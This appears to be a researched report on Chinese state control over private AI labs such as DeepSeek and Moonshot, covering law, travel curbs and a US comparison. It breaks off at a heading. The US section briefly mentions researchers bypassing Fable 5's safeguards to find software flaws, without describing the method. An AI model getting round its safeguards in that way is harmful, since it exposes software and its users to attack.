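# Chinese state control over private frontier AI labs: direction or supervision?

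## Who are China's frontier AI labs, and which authorities can act on them?

China's frontier AI labs are the companies, and divisions of companies, that train general-purpose AI models near the best in the world. The main ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, StepFun, the Qwen team at Alibaba and the Seed team at ByteDance. All of them are nominally private, meaning that private persons legally own and run them, whatever influence the state has in practice. Press reports and new rules since early 2025 show the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it leads) tightening its control over the labs, including their staff travel, chip purchases and foreign investors. How far that control extends is disputed. A government supervises labs if it inspects them and forbids some things, and directs them if it decides what they research and for whom. The distinction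 matters for predicting where Chinese AI goes next, because founders' plans would be the better guide under supervision and officials' plans under direction.

### The labs

| Lab | Founded | Owner | Home city | Flagship model or model line, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Founder Liang Wenfeng has control; the parent is his hedge fund, High-Flyer | Hangzhou | V4.1-Flash |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Founders and outside investors, Alibaba among them | Beijing | Kimi K3, with a newer Kimi upgrade since October |
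| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 2019 | Founders and public shareholders; trades in Hong Kong | Beijing | GLM-5.3 |
| MiniMax | 2021–22 | Founders and public shareholders; trades in Hong Kong | Shanghai | MiniMax M series |
| StepFun | 2023 | Founders and outside investors | Shanghai | Step series |
| Qwen team | 2023 | Alibaba Group, which trades in New York and Hong Kong | Hangzhou | Qwen series |
| Seed team | 2023 | ByteDance, an unlisted company | Beijing | Seed series, which runs the Doubao chatbot |

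DeepSeek grew out of a fund that trades shares by algorithm, and it had no outside investors when its R1 model made it famous in January 2025. Its flagship, V4.1-Flash, is the smallest model of a new family but did better than the larger V4-Pro, so DeepSeek began phasing out V4-Pro in September and sending its traffic to Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek updated Flash on 17 October (TechNode, *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai is the current international brand of Zhipu (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026), which came out of a research group at Tsinghua University.

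These labs are near the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, of which it has 2.8 trillion. Moonshot said the model performs almost as well as Fable, the leading model of the American company Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). A month earlier, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a worldwide ranking of web-development models, according to Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026).

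The labs also compete hard with one another, and investors react to rivals' releases. On the day Kimi K3 came out, Zhipu's shares fell 28% and MiniMax's nearly 16%, according to *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. So when a lab changes course, pressure from a ministry is only one possible cause.

### What "private" means in Chinese law

The governing statute is the Private Economy Promotion Law. According to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Party general secretary Xi Jinping told a round table of private firms on 17 February 2025 that China meant to support them, and the law followed on 30 April. NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025) shows that the government had opened public consultation on a draft in October 2024, too early for the law to have been a response to DeepSeek. The law covers the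 whole private sector, which China's State Council credits with more than 60 percent of GDP and 80 percent of urban jobs.

Whether a lab is legally private depends on who controls it. Article 77 of the law, *中华人民共和国民营经济促进法* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2025), covers profit-making companies, unincorporated organisations and one-person businesses in mainland China in which Chinese citizens hold the controlling shares or have actual control. It also covers whatever those businesses control in turn. Under that wording, a state fund could buy a minority stake in a lab and the lab would stay private, so an outsider can infer little from the label alone about who has a say. A lab with foreign investors also falls under the foreign-investment laws.

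The law's promises to such firms are broad:

- They have the same legal status, market opportunities and right to develop as any other business, and equal access to capital, technology, staff and data.
- Nobody may infringe their property, their owners' personal rights or their autonomy in running the business.
- Officials who investigate a firm should disturb its normal work as little as possible, and may restrain a person's liberty only on the grounds and by the procedures in law.
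- A firm that disputes an official measure may ask for administrative review or sue.

The law gives firms autonomy in running their business, which is the closest it comes to guaranteeing that a lab can choose its own research. But it also requires private firms and the people who run them to support the Party's leadership (Article 5), says firms should align their work with the state's overall priorities (Article 35), and gives Party branches inside them a role of political guidance (Article 34). Under Article 27, the state is to guide private firms towards basic and frontier research in line with national strategic needs, industry trends and the world frontier of science. Article 28 adds support for capable firms that take the lead in national technology projects. The operative verbs are "guide" and "support", and the law has no penalty for a firm that researches something else. It therefore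 provides for steering, in which the state changes a lab's choices through money, access, praise or pressure that the lab could resist, though not without consequences.

In *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, Jamie Horsley (2025), a specialist in Chinese administrative law at Yale, finds little new in these promises. Horsley grants that the final text tightened some protections and that officials who break the law in their treatment of private firms now face personal sanctions. But legislators dropped a draft clause requiring governments to report regularly to the people's congresses on their efforts for the private economy. They also left out compensation for general policy changes that wipe out a firm's expected profits. And private firms seldom sue, since they need to stay on good terms with their regulators. The Diplomat (2025) concluded more bluntly that a private enterprise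 in China has to operate under Party leadership. It gave a reported case from outside AI, in which officials pressed the online retailer JD.com to buy up goods from exporters for sale in China.

Labs have the right to sue, but if a lab never takes a ministry to court, there is no public record of where its autonomy ends. The statute is therefore better evidence of the powers officials may claim than of the demands labs can refuse.

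### Duties that bind every firm

Foreign governments worry more about other laws, which apply to every organisation in China, state or private. The best known is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs their work can be warned, detained for up to fifteen days or, in serious cases, prosecuted.

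Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations ill-defined and open-ended. This seems right, because the law doesn't list what "necessary" assistance includes. On paper, the agencies must respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, stay within their powers, and not leak business secrets. A firm that thinks they have broken these rules may complain, but the complaint goes to another state body.

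A separate statute covers data. Article 35 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina, requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. Refusing carries a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, at most about $70,000. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 Sparks $30B Valuation Race* (2026), in The News International, put Moonshot's value above $20 billion. Such a fine would not deter a company worth that much, so if labs comply, it is presumably because of everything else the state can withhold. Other articles give the state stronger powers. It may open a national security review of any data handling that could affect national security, and the outcome is final. Firms also need approval before giving foreign courts or police any data stored in mainland China.

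The third statute, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), obliges companies and citizens to guard state secrets, which can include matters of science and technology. A lab's training method becomes a state secret only if someone classifies it through a legal procedure, on the ground that a leak could harm national security or interests. The lab could then no longer publish the method or discuss it freely with foreign colleagues.

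Together these laws let the state see and take much of what a lab already has and keep some of it inside China, but none of them gives officials the power to decide what model the lab builds next.

### The authorities

Several bodies hold powers over a lab, and they differ a lot in kind.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator of online content and public AI services, can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public until it has passed filing, the procedure of submission, testing and listing before launch.
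- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls and can refuse a lab permission to send controlled technology abroad.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, reviews foreign investment and can stop a foreigner from buying into a lab.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecoms and internet businesses, sets technical standards and polices data security in its own sectors.
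- The Ministry of Science and Technology hands out research money and places in national projects, so its hold on a lab is mostly the hold of a funder.
- The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, can require a lab's help, and its officers can, with the right papers, enter restricted premises, question people and inspect files.
- Provincial governments, which include the cities of Beijing and Shanghai, can offer a lab land, subsidies and computing power, enforce national rules on it and write rules of their own.

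The Party ranks above all of these. Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership, according to a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The CAC also serves as the office of a Party commission.

Article 44 of the Data Security Law allows regulators who find a fairly serious risk in how a firm handles data to call the firm in for a talk and require it to change its practices. The article does not require them to publish what they asked for. Much of what outsiders hear about the labs concerns informal guidance, meaning instructions that officials give orally or in private without a published legal order. Talks under Article 44 would leave a similarly limited public record.

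### Why local and central officials may disagree

In news reports, "the state" can mean a central ministry or a city government, and the two want different things from a lab. A city gains jobs, tax revenue and prestige when a lab grows, but it bears little of the loss if one of the lab's techniques leaks abroad. The security services and ministries in Beijing are held responsible for the leak. Hangzhou therefore has good reason to want DeepSeek to hire, raise money and sell overseas, while a central official may see a risk in the same plans.

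The Private Economy Promotion Law forbids local governments to break contracts and policy promises because the officials in charge have changed (Article 70), and bans enforcement raids into other regions for economic gain (Article 64). These bans suggest that national legislators know such conduct occurs and that local interests diverge. Provinces do follow the central government on politics. The private-sector regulations of Shanghai Municipality (2026), home to MiniMax and StepFun, repeat the duty to uphold Party leadership. Provinces have more discretion over money and over data, where each region draws up its own catalogue of the "important data" that needs special protection. A Shanghai subsidy is therefore weak evidence of a central government plan, and a ban imposed by the central government may go against Shanghai's wishes.

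### The platform campaign of 2020–2022

The Chinese state had strong power over private technology firms before 2025. In September 2020 the Party's General Office issued an opinion on strengthening the Party's leadership over private business (*中共中央办公厅印发《关于加强新时代民营经济统战工作的意见》*, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS). That November regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 the CAC opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it had listed in New York, and had its app removed from Chinese app stores. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan. Also in July 2021 the government ordered online tutoring companies to become non-profits, which, as Horsley notes, wiped out billions of dollars in market value. The state could therefore already have stopped a lab's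 share sale or pulled its chatbot in 2022. "Tightening" since 2025 has to mean something more, such as control over matters that the earlier campaign against platform companies mostly left alone (where researchers may travel, which chips a firm buys, what it chooses to study), or control before a lab acts instead of after.

### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
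- 17 February 2025: Xi Jinping meets the heads of private firms in Beijing.
- March 2025: Press reports describe DeepSeek staff handing over their passports.
- 30 April 2025: The legislature adopts the Private Economy Promotion Law.
- 1 September 2025: Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect.
- September 2025: Press reports describe a CAC instruction to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market.
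- 1 January 2026: Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law take effect.
- January 2026: Zhipu and MiniMax begin trading in Hong Kong.
- January 2026: MOFCOM announces a review of the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese founders.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- 10 September 2026: DeepSeek announces V4.1-Flash.
- Late October 2026: Moonshot launches an upgraded Kimi with deliberate limits on its capacity for cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

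## What would count as directing a lab rather than supervising it?

The 2020–2022 campaign against platform companies showed that Chinese officials could stop or punish a private firm. Making a company build what the state wants takes a different kind of power. Supervision, steering and direction differ in who chooses the work and in whether the lab can refuse:

- Under supervision, the state inspects and can forbid, but the lab chooses its work within those limits.
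- Under steering, the state offers rewards or applies pressure, and the lab can refuse at a cost.
- Under direction, the state decides what the lab works on, with what means or for whom, and the lab cannot in practice refuse.

Direction and steering differ in the consequences of refusing. A founder can always refuse in some sense, if only by closing the company, so "cannot in practice refuse" has to mean that after refusing, the lab would lose its business or the founder would lose their liberty. If a lab turns down a ministry, loses a subsidy and carries on, the ministry was steering.

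Supervision can be harsher than direction. A regulator who takes a chatbot offline for a month over banned content is only supervising the lab, but may harm it more than an official who directs it to use a tenth of its computing power on a model for a ministry.

### Seven decision areas

A state can direct one part of a lab's work and leave the rest alone, so the question needs a separate answer for each of seven decision areas. The observations in this table are hypothetical.

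| Decision area | Would show supervision | Would show direction |
|---|---|---|
| Research aims | Officials ban work on one dangerous capability, and the lab picks its projects from everything else | Officials assign the lab a project, or make it drop one to free people for a state plan |
| Chips | Officials bar a chip that fails a security review, and the lab buys what it likes from the rest | Officials make a lab train on a named supplier's chips after its engineers had chosen others |
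| Data | Inspectors check that the lab obtained its training data lawfully | Officials decide which data the lab trains on, or make it pool its data with a state project |
| Staff | Researchers who know secrets need permission to travel | Officials appoint the chief scientist or move researchers to other work |
| Release | A regulator vetoes a model until it stops producing unsafe content | Officials order the lab to publish or withhold a given model, whatever the lab changes in it |
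| Capital | A reviewer blocks a foreign buyer | Officials choose the lab's investor or decide how it spends the money |
| Customers | Officials forbid sales to a hostile army | Officials make the lab serve their own army, or reserve its best model for users they have picked |

Bans can have the same effect as an order. If officials forbid every foreign chip and only one Chinese company makes a usable substitute, the lab has as little choice as if they had named the supplier. Whether a ban counts as direction therefore depends on how many real options it leaves the lab.

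Of these areas, research aims matter most, because control over them most directly determines what frontier work a lab does. Chips come next, because a lab short of computing power has to drop projects no matter who chose them. Even complete control over a lab's customers can leave its researchers free to study what they like, at least while the lab has money.

### Why ownership is a poor guide

Ownership may be a misleading guide to whether the state directs a lab. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argue in *Beyond Ownership* that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned firms, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest.

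Their best example involving state-owned companies comes from real estate. In March 2010 the agency that oversees the central government's companies told 78 of them to leave the real-estate business, to help hold down house prices. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had left, and many had expanded their property businesses instead. The same agency planned to fold about two dozen smaller state companies into one holding company. A year after the holding company opened, it had acquired only one of them.

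Private firms were sometimes less able to resist. In 2010 the NDRC, worried about food prices, called in the main cooking-oil producers three times and at one meeting ordered them to freeze prices for four months. They complied, although the NDRC's formal power over prices covered only a short list of goods. In 2009 a state-owned steel group took 67% of Rizhao Steel, a private rival in Shandong, under a restructuring plan that the provincial government had drawn up. Rizhao's owner, Du Shuanghua, objected repeatedly and tried to prevent the deal by putting 30% of the company's assets into a firm listed in Hong Kong.

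By the definitions above, the price freeze was supervision because the producers still decided what to make and whom to sell it to, though it had little basis in law. The steel takeover was direction over capital. Both cases are old and come from industries with little in common with AI, and Milhaupt and Zheng call their own evidence on state-owned firms circumstantial. The cases still show that being private would not protect a lab from state control, and that a state shareholding would not prove that a lab obeys the state.

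Milhaupt and Zheng attribute the pattern to "capture", by which they mean that large firms of every kind win advantages from the state by aligning themselves with its leaders' goals. They found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private firms, and of eight of its ten largest internet firms, were or had been members of party-state bodies such as people's congresses. These bodies have little power, and they suggest that entrepreneurs join to signal loyalty and build ties with banks and regulators. If so, a founder's seat or a subsidy could mean that the lab is using the state, and an outsider can learn little from either about who picks the lab's projects.

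### Party-state capitalism

The political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022) that China's system changed after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Under state capitalism, a government uses state ownership, cheap credit and industrial policy to develop the economy. Under the newer system, which they call party-state capitalism, the Party puts political control and managing risk ahead of fast growth. In *Party-state capitalism in China*, they argue that the Party puts its political survival above its development goals.

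They describe two marks of this system, the Party's expanding reach inside firms and its demand for political loyalty from firms and the people who run them. They report that 1.88 million non-state firms, 73% of the total, had Party cells by 2018. They also describe a 2016 deal in which the newspaper People's Daily took 1% of a Beijing internet company and named a director with a veto over content. As an example of the demand for loyalty, they cite the property developer Ren Zhiqiang, who received an eighteen-year sentence for corruption after calling Xi Jinping a clown.

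Most of this is control by veto and punishment. A director's power to strike out content does not include deciding what the company builds, and a critic's prison sentence is a warning to other businesspeople to keep quiet, not an instruction about what to make. The theory therefore fits close supervision at least as well as direction.

Technology that the Party treats as a security matter may be an exception. Pearson and colleagues describe how Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying alarmed Chinese leaders over their dependence on foreign equipment, and how plans to replace that equipment followed. Officials who see AI chips the same way have a motive to decide which ones a lab uses.

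### Steering by money

The economist Barry Naughton puts more weight on money. *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy, 1978 to 2020* (Naughton 2021) uses Chinese policymakers' own phrase for the system, a "government-steered market economy". Naughton's later chapter, *Grand Steerage as the New Paradigm for State-Economy Relations*, explains that officials set a broad goal, such as leading the world in innovation by 2050, and push money towards it through investment funds, subsidies, tax breaks and loans from state banks. The investment funds are structured like venture capital funds. A managing partner, usually a government or financial agency, picks the investments, while the other partners put up money and meet occasionally to approve the strategy. By mid-2020 these funds had an authorised size of 11.27 trillion yuan, about 11% of that year's GDP.

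Naughton also notes that the state regulated many new sectors lightly or not at all, waited for winners to emerge, and only then treated them as national champions and watched them more closely. Huawei, Alibaba and Didi all fit this pattern. DeepSeek's early history looks similar, since the press reports about its staff's passports came two months after R1 made it famous. If the pattern holds, tighter control is partly a sign that a lab has already succeeded on a research course its founders set.

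According to Naughton, Xi dropped much of this restraint in the summer of 2021, and officials pressed Alibaba and other profitable companies into "voluntary" gifts to charity. Writing in May 2022, Naughton expected a return to something like the old model, because the new measures had shaken business owners' confidence and growth was suffering. Most of today's labs did not yet exist. But if he is right about the state's general habit, steering is the most likely relation between the state and any given lab, and an observer who considers only supervision and direction will misclassify many cases of it.

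### When a lab guesses what officials want

All of these accounts face the same difficulty, which is that it is hard to tell from outside whether a firm acted under direct pressure or on its own guess about what the state wanted. A founder might read the state's plans, guess that officials would like to see a model trained on Chinese chips, and train one before anybody asks. The state would then get the same result as if it had given an order. Milhaupt and Zheng describe the pressure behind such guesses, writing that a Chinese firm can grow by "nestling up to the state" or keep its distance and risk ending up on the margins. Pearson and colleagues write that businesses with a lot at stake in China have changed what they say and do because of "either direct pressure or self-censorship".

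A critic could conclude that the distinction between direction and supervision only reflects how overtly the state has to act, since a founder who always correctly guesses what the state wants never receives an order and so looks free on paper.

An observer can distinguish direction from supervision by looking at cases where the lab and the state wanted different things. When they want the same thing, the lab's behaviour is consistent with either. For each case, the observer needs to know what the lab had planned (from its purchases, hiring or published roadmaps), what officials wanted, who prevailed and what consequences the loser faced. The state companies that kept their property arms after 2010 defied an order and went mostly unpunished, while Du Shuanghua lost his company after fighting one.

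This mostly works, but open conflicts will be rarest where labs most anticipate what the state wants. Those that reach the press probably overrepresent stubborn founders and clumsy officials, and years without an open conflict prove little. Anticipation can still leave evidence. If several labs change course within weeks of a leader's speech, and no new product or price explains it, they were probably reacting to the speech. That counts as steering as long as a lab that ignored the speech would have survived.

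### How much one sign can prove

Some signs would appear whether the state was directing the labs or only supervising them. A sign's likelihood ratio measures how well it distinguishes between the two. It is the probability of the sign if the state directs the labs, divided by its probability if the state only supervises them. Multiplying the odds of direction against supervision before seeing the sign by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. The numbers here are invented to show the method, and they leave out steering to keep the arithmetic short.

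| Sign | Probability under direction | Probability under supervision | Likelihood ratio | Even odds move to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A curb on researchers' travel | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 1.3 | 56% for direction |
| An order that overrides a lab's choice of chips | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| A press report of such an order | 0.52 | 0.17 | about 3 | 75% |

Restricting researchers' travel is very weak evidence that a state directs its labs. A state that directs them would very likely do it, but a state that only wanted to stop secrets from leaking might well do the same. A state order about chips is much stronger evidence, because a state that only supervises its labs seldom has a reason to give one.

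Outsiders rarely see the order itself, however, and the reports they read can be wrong. The last row uses assumed probabilities of 80% that the press reports an order when there is one and 10% that it reports an order when there is none. Under direction, the probability of a report is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.52. Under supervision, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.17. The possibility of error therefore cuts the ratio from 6 to about 3.

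Suppose three newspapers carry the story. If all three relied on the same anonymous official, the second and third reports add nothing, and the probability of direction should stay at 75%. If they had separate sources, they could still only establish that the order happened, which would raise the ratio back towards 6 and no higher. Multiplying the ratios for the three reports, as if each were independent evidence of direction, would give about 29 and a probability of 97%, which is too high in either case.

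The absence of overrides is also evidence. If an observer could be certain that officials had never overridden a lab's choice of chips, the likelihood ratio of direction to supervision would be 0.4 to 0.9, and the probability of direction would fall to 31%. But outsiders can't be certain of this, because officials can give instructions orally.

### A test outside China: the June 2026 order on Anthropic

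A US case helps check the definitions. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners in cyber defence. Three days later the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models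 off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, both its own and other companies', could find the same flaws. According to the administration's account, reported by Axios in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised its concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

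This conflict case is unusually well documented. Anthropic published its disagreement on the day of the order but complied. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

On 26 June the government partly lifted the order, letting Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models.

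On release, this was supervision, though it came close to direction because officials withheld two named models. They gave a security reason and relented after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. A lab still decides what to build if it can get its model back by fixing a fault.

The order was still poor supervision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called its breadth unprecedented. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explained that Lutnick had stretched laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model. In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked what criteria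 would get the order lifted and whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard. Without published criteria, Anthropic could not know in advance that a repair would be enough.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the US government dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's published list includes earlier government access to new models, teams to work on "shared government priorities" and significant computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued older work, and Anthropic presented it as its own proposal. But Anthropic negotiated while officials were keeping its best products off the market, so the agreement looks like direction, and it extended to research and computing power.

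Control over customers came closest to direction. From 26 to 30 June, officials decided by name which organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic could still turn any of them away. It had limited Mythos to chosen partners from the start, so the main change was that officials now chose the organisations.

OpenAI had a milder version of Anthropic's experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government had asked for the limit, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. An observer who counted only orders would miss this case, even though OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a lab that received one.

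In Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. The refusal hurt Anthropic, but it stayed in business, so the Pentagon was steering the company, though with little success.

A Chinese version of the June dispute would probably leave less of a record. The News noted that China's restrictions on its major AI companies are generally built into the models before release. A lab that has already removed whatever officials dislike has nothing to recall, so outsiders see no dispute.

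## What is known about passports and travel permission?

Almost everything outsiders know about travel curbs on Chinese AI researchers comes from four press reports, all of which rely on anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal published the first on 28 February 2025. The American technology outlet The Information followed in March 2025, and Bloomberg published two more on 26 May and 28 September 2026. China's published rule on exit bans, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026, but it differs in important ways from the practice the reports describe.

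### The warnings of February 2025

The Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling the country's leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. It cited people familiar with the matter, without specifying how many or whether they worked for the government or the labs. According to the Taipei Times, officials were discouraging executives in AI, robotics and other strategic industries from visiting the US or its allies unless they absolutely had to. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterward what they had done and whom they had met. China's State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

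Nover (2025), in a summary for GZERO Media, noted that there was no official ban. The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, where all seven main labs are based. Local governments usually want their labs to do business abroad, so when three of them give the same warning at about the same time, a central body has probably told them to.

The Journal gave two examples. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but this is weak evidence because founders decline such invitations for many reasons. The founder of another major AI start-up cancelled a trip to the US in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. That case is better evidence because the Journal reported the cause. It also means officials were giving such instructions before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so the curbs can't be only a reaction to that model.

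### DeepSeek's passports

About two weeks later, The Information reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek's executives had barred some of the staff who develop its models from travelling abroad freely. According to NDTV's summary of the report, DeepSeek's parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, mainly in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval. Two other people told The Information that Zhejiang's government was screening potential investors.

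The number of people affected is unclear. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time and High-Flyer about 200, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. Even a policy covering every DeepSeek researcher would have affected a tiny share of China's AI workforce.

Later retellings changed who took the passports and when. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first says that the Chinese government confiscated them, then a few lines later says that High-Flyer did. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which covers Bloomberg's May 2026 report, places the DeepSeek episode "earlier this year", but the Asia Business Daily and other outlets were already covering it in March 2025. This error shortens the gap between the DeepSeek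 episode and the wider curbs from fourteen months to two, making a gradual spread of restrictions look like a sudden clampdown.

The Next Web also reports, citing Bloomberg, that top engineers at other private firms surrender their passports to their employers. But the opening of Bloomberg's report describes people who need official approval to travel, which is a different arrangement. DeepSeek is therefore the only lab where there is decent evidence that an employer holds passports.

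### Company policy or government instruction?

The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether DeepSeek's managers or the Chinese authorities were behind the restrictions. This is still unconfirmed, but there is enough evidence to make a guess.

The wording of The Information's report is the best reason to think the company itself decided to restrict travel. The reporters attributed the travel restriction to company executives and, in the next sentence, the investor screening to the provincial government. If their sources had blamed officials for both, the reporters would presumably have written that, since it would have been the bigger story.

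DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to hold on to its employees. In its first external fundraising, in 2026, it reportedly made investors promise not to recruit them or encourage them to found competing companies. GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) traces this to a publication affiliated with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, which reported that Liang set out the condition in a four-hour online meeting in May. A founder worried about poaching might have held employees' passports without any prompting from the state.

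Poaching explains the passports less well than it first seems. A researcher needs no passport to join ByteDance or Alibaba, and Chinese rivals were at least as likely as foreign ones to want DeepSeek's staff. Holding passports only helps prevent departures abroad, which officials in Zhejiang were worried about in the same weeks. The reported purpose also suggests state involvement. According to dev.ua, relaying a post by Kylie Robison of The Verge about The Information's report, it was to protect information that might amount to trade secrets or even state secrets. A hedge fund has good reason to guard its trade secrets, but it would be less likely to think about state secrets unless an official had raised the subject.

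Most likely, officials made their concerns clear and DeepSeek's executives chose a way to address them that also suited the company. It is not known whether the officials specifically asked for the passports. If they only hinted, and DeepSeek could have ignored the hint and accepted a worse relationship with the province, this was steering. If they gave High-Flyer a list of names, it was an order carried out by a private employer.

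### Approval before travel

Bloomberg's report of May 2026 is the first to describe government agencies imposing a requirement directly on staff at private labs. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), agencies had begun requiring some staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad. The requirement applied to people who do advanced AI work and whom the agencies regard as strategically important. "Relevant authorities" could mean a ministry, the police or a city government. Bloomberg again relied on anonymous sources familiar with the matter.

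Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, added from the same report that the people affected included founders, researchers and executives, and that officials were choosing them by the importance of their work to the country, not by seniority alone. A young engineer who can keep a huge training run stable might therefore need permission when a vice-president for sales does not. The sources did not specify how many people were on the list or which roles it covered. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Information Age. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*.

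After the 2025 warnings, an executive could still travel to California if he or she judged the trip necessary, but those subject to the approval requirement cannot go until an official agrees. The requirement also covers foreign travel in general, while the warnings concerned America and its allies.

China has long limited foreign travel by executives of state-owned companies, nuclear scientists and important university researchers (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk). State bodies in China also often keep the passports of their senior staff. In those cases, the state is restricting its own employees or people who work on its weapons, and an engineer at Alibaba is neither. By requiring such engineers to get approval for travel, the state treats a nominally private lab, for this one purpose, much like one it owns.

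### Families

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the curbs had widened to relatives, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA gives a full account of the report. Agencies had recently begun telling AI specialists about broader restrictions, which applied to well-known start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies. The spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip firms now needed Beijing's permission for even short trips abroad. Two sources told Bloomberg that agencies had already informed several specialists that their families' travel needed approval, and officials planned to lengthen the list over time. Bloomberg also now dated the first restrictions on private-sector AI staff to the beginning of 2026, months before its May report.

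黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令*, another Newtalk article on the same report, stresses that the rule was not a blanket ban on travel by the people affected or their relatives, and that it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone on the list. Restricting relatives would not be new, since 吳 notes that the older limits on people in sensitive posts sometimes extended to their families.

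Over nineteen months, three newsrooms each reported official pressure on AI researchers' travel or a lab's own restrictions on it. They could have shared a source, but it is very unlikely that all three were wrong that some state curbs exist. The details are less certain because each comes from a single newsroom. Only The Information reported on the passports at DeepSeek, and only Bloomberg reported the approvals and the rule on families, perhaps relying on the same people in May and September. The Ukrainian, Taiwanese and Australian articles preserve some of Bloomberg's text but add no evidence of their own. It is reasonable to treat the 2026 approval system as very probable and its extension to families as probable.

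### Reasons for the curbs

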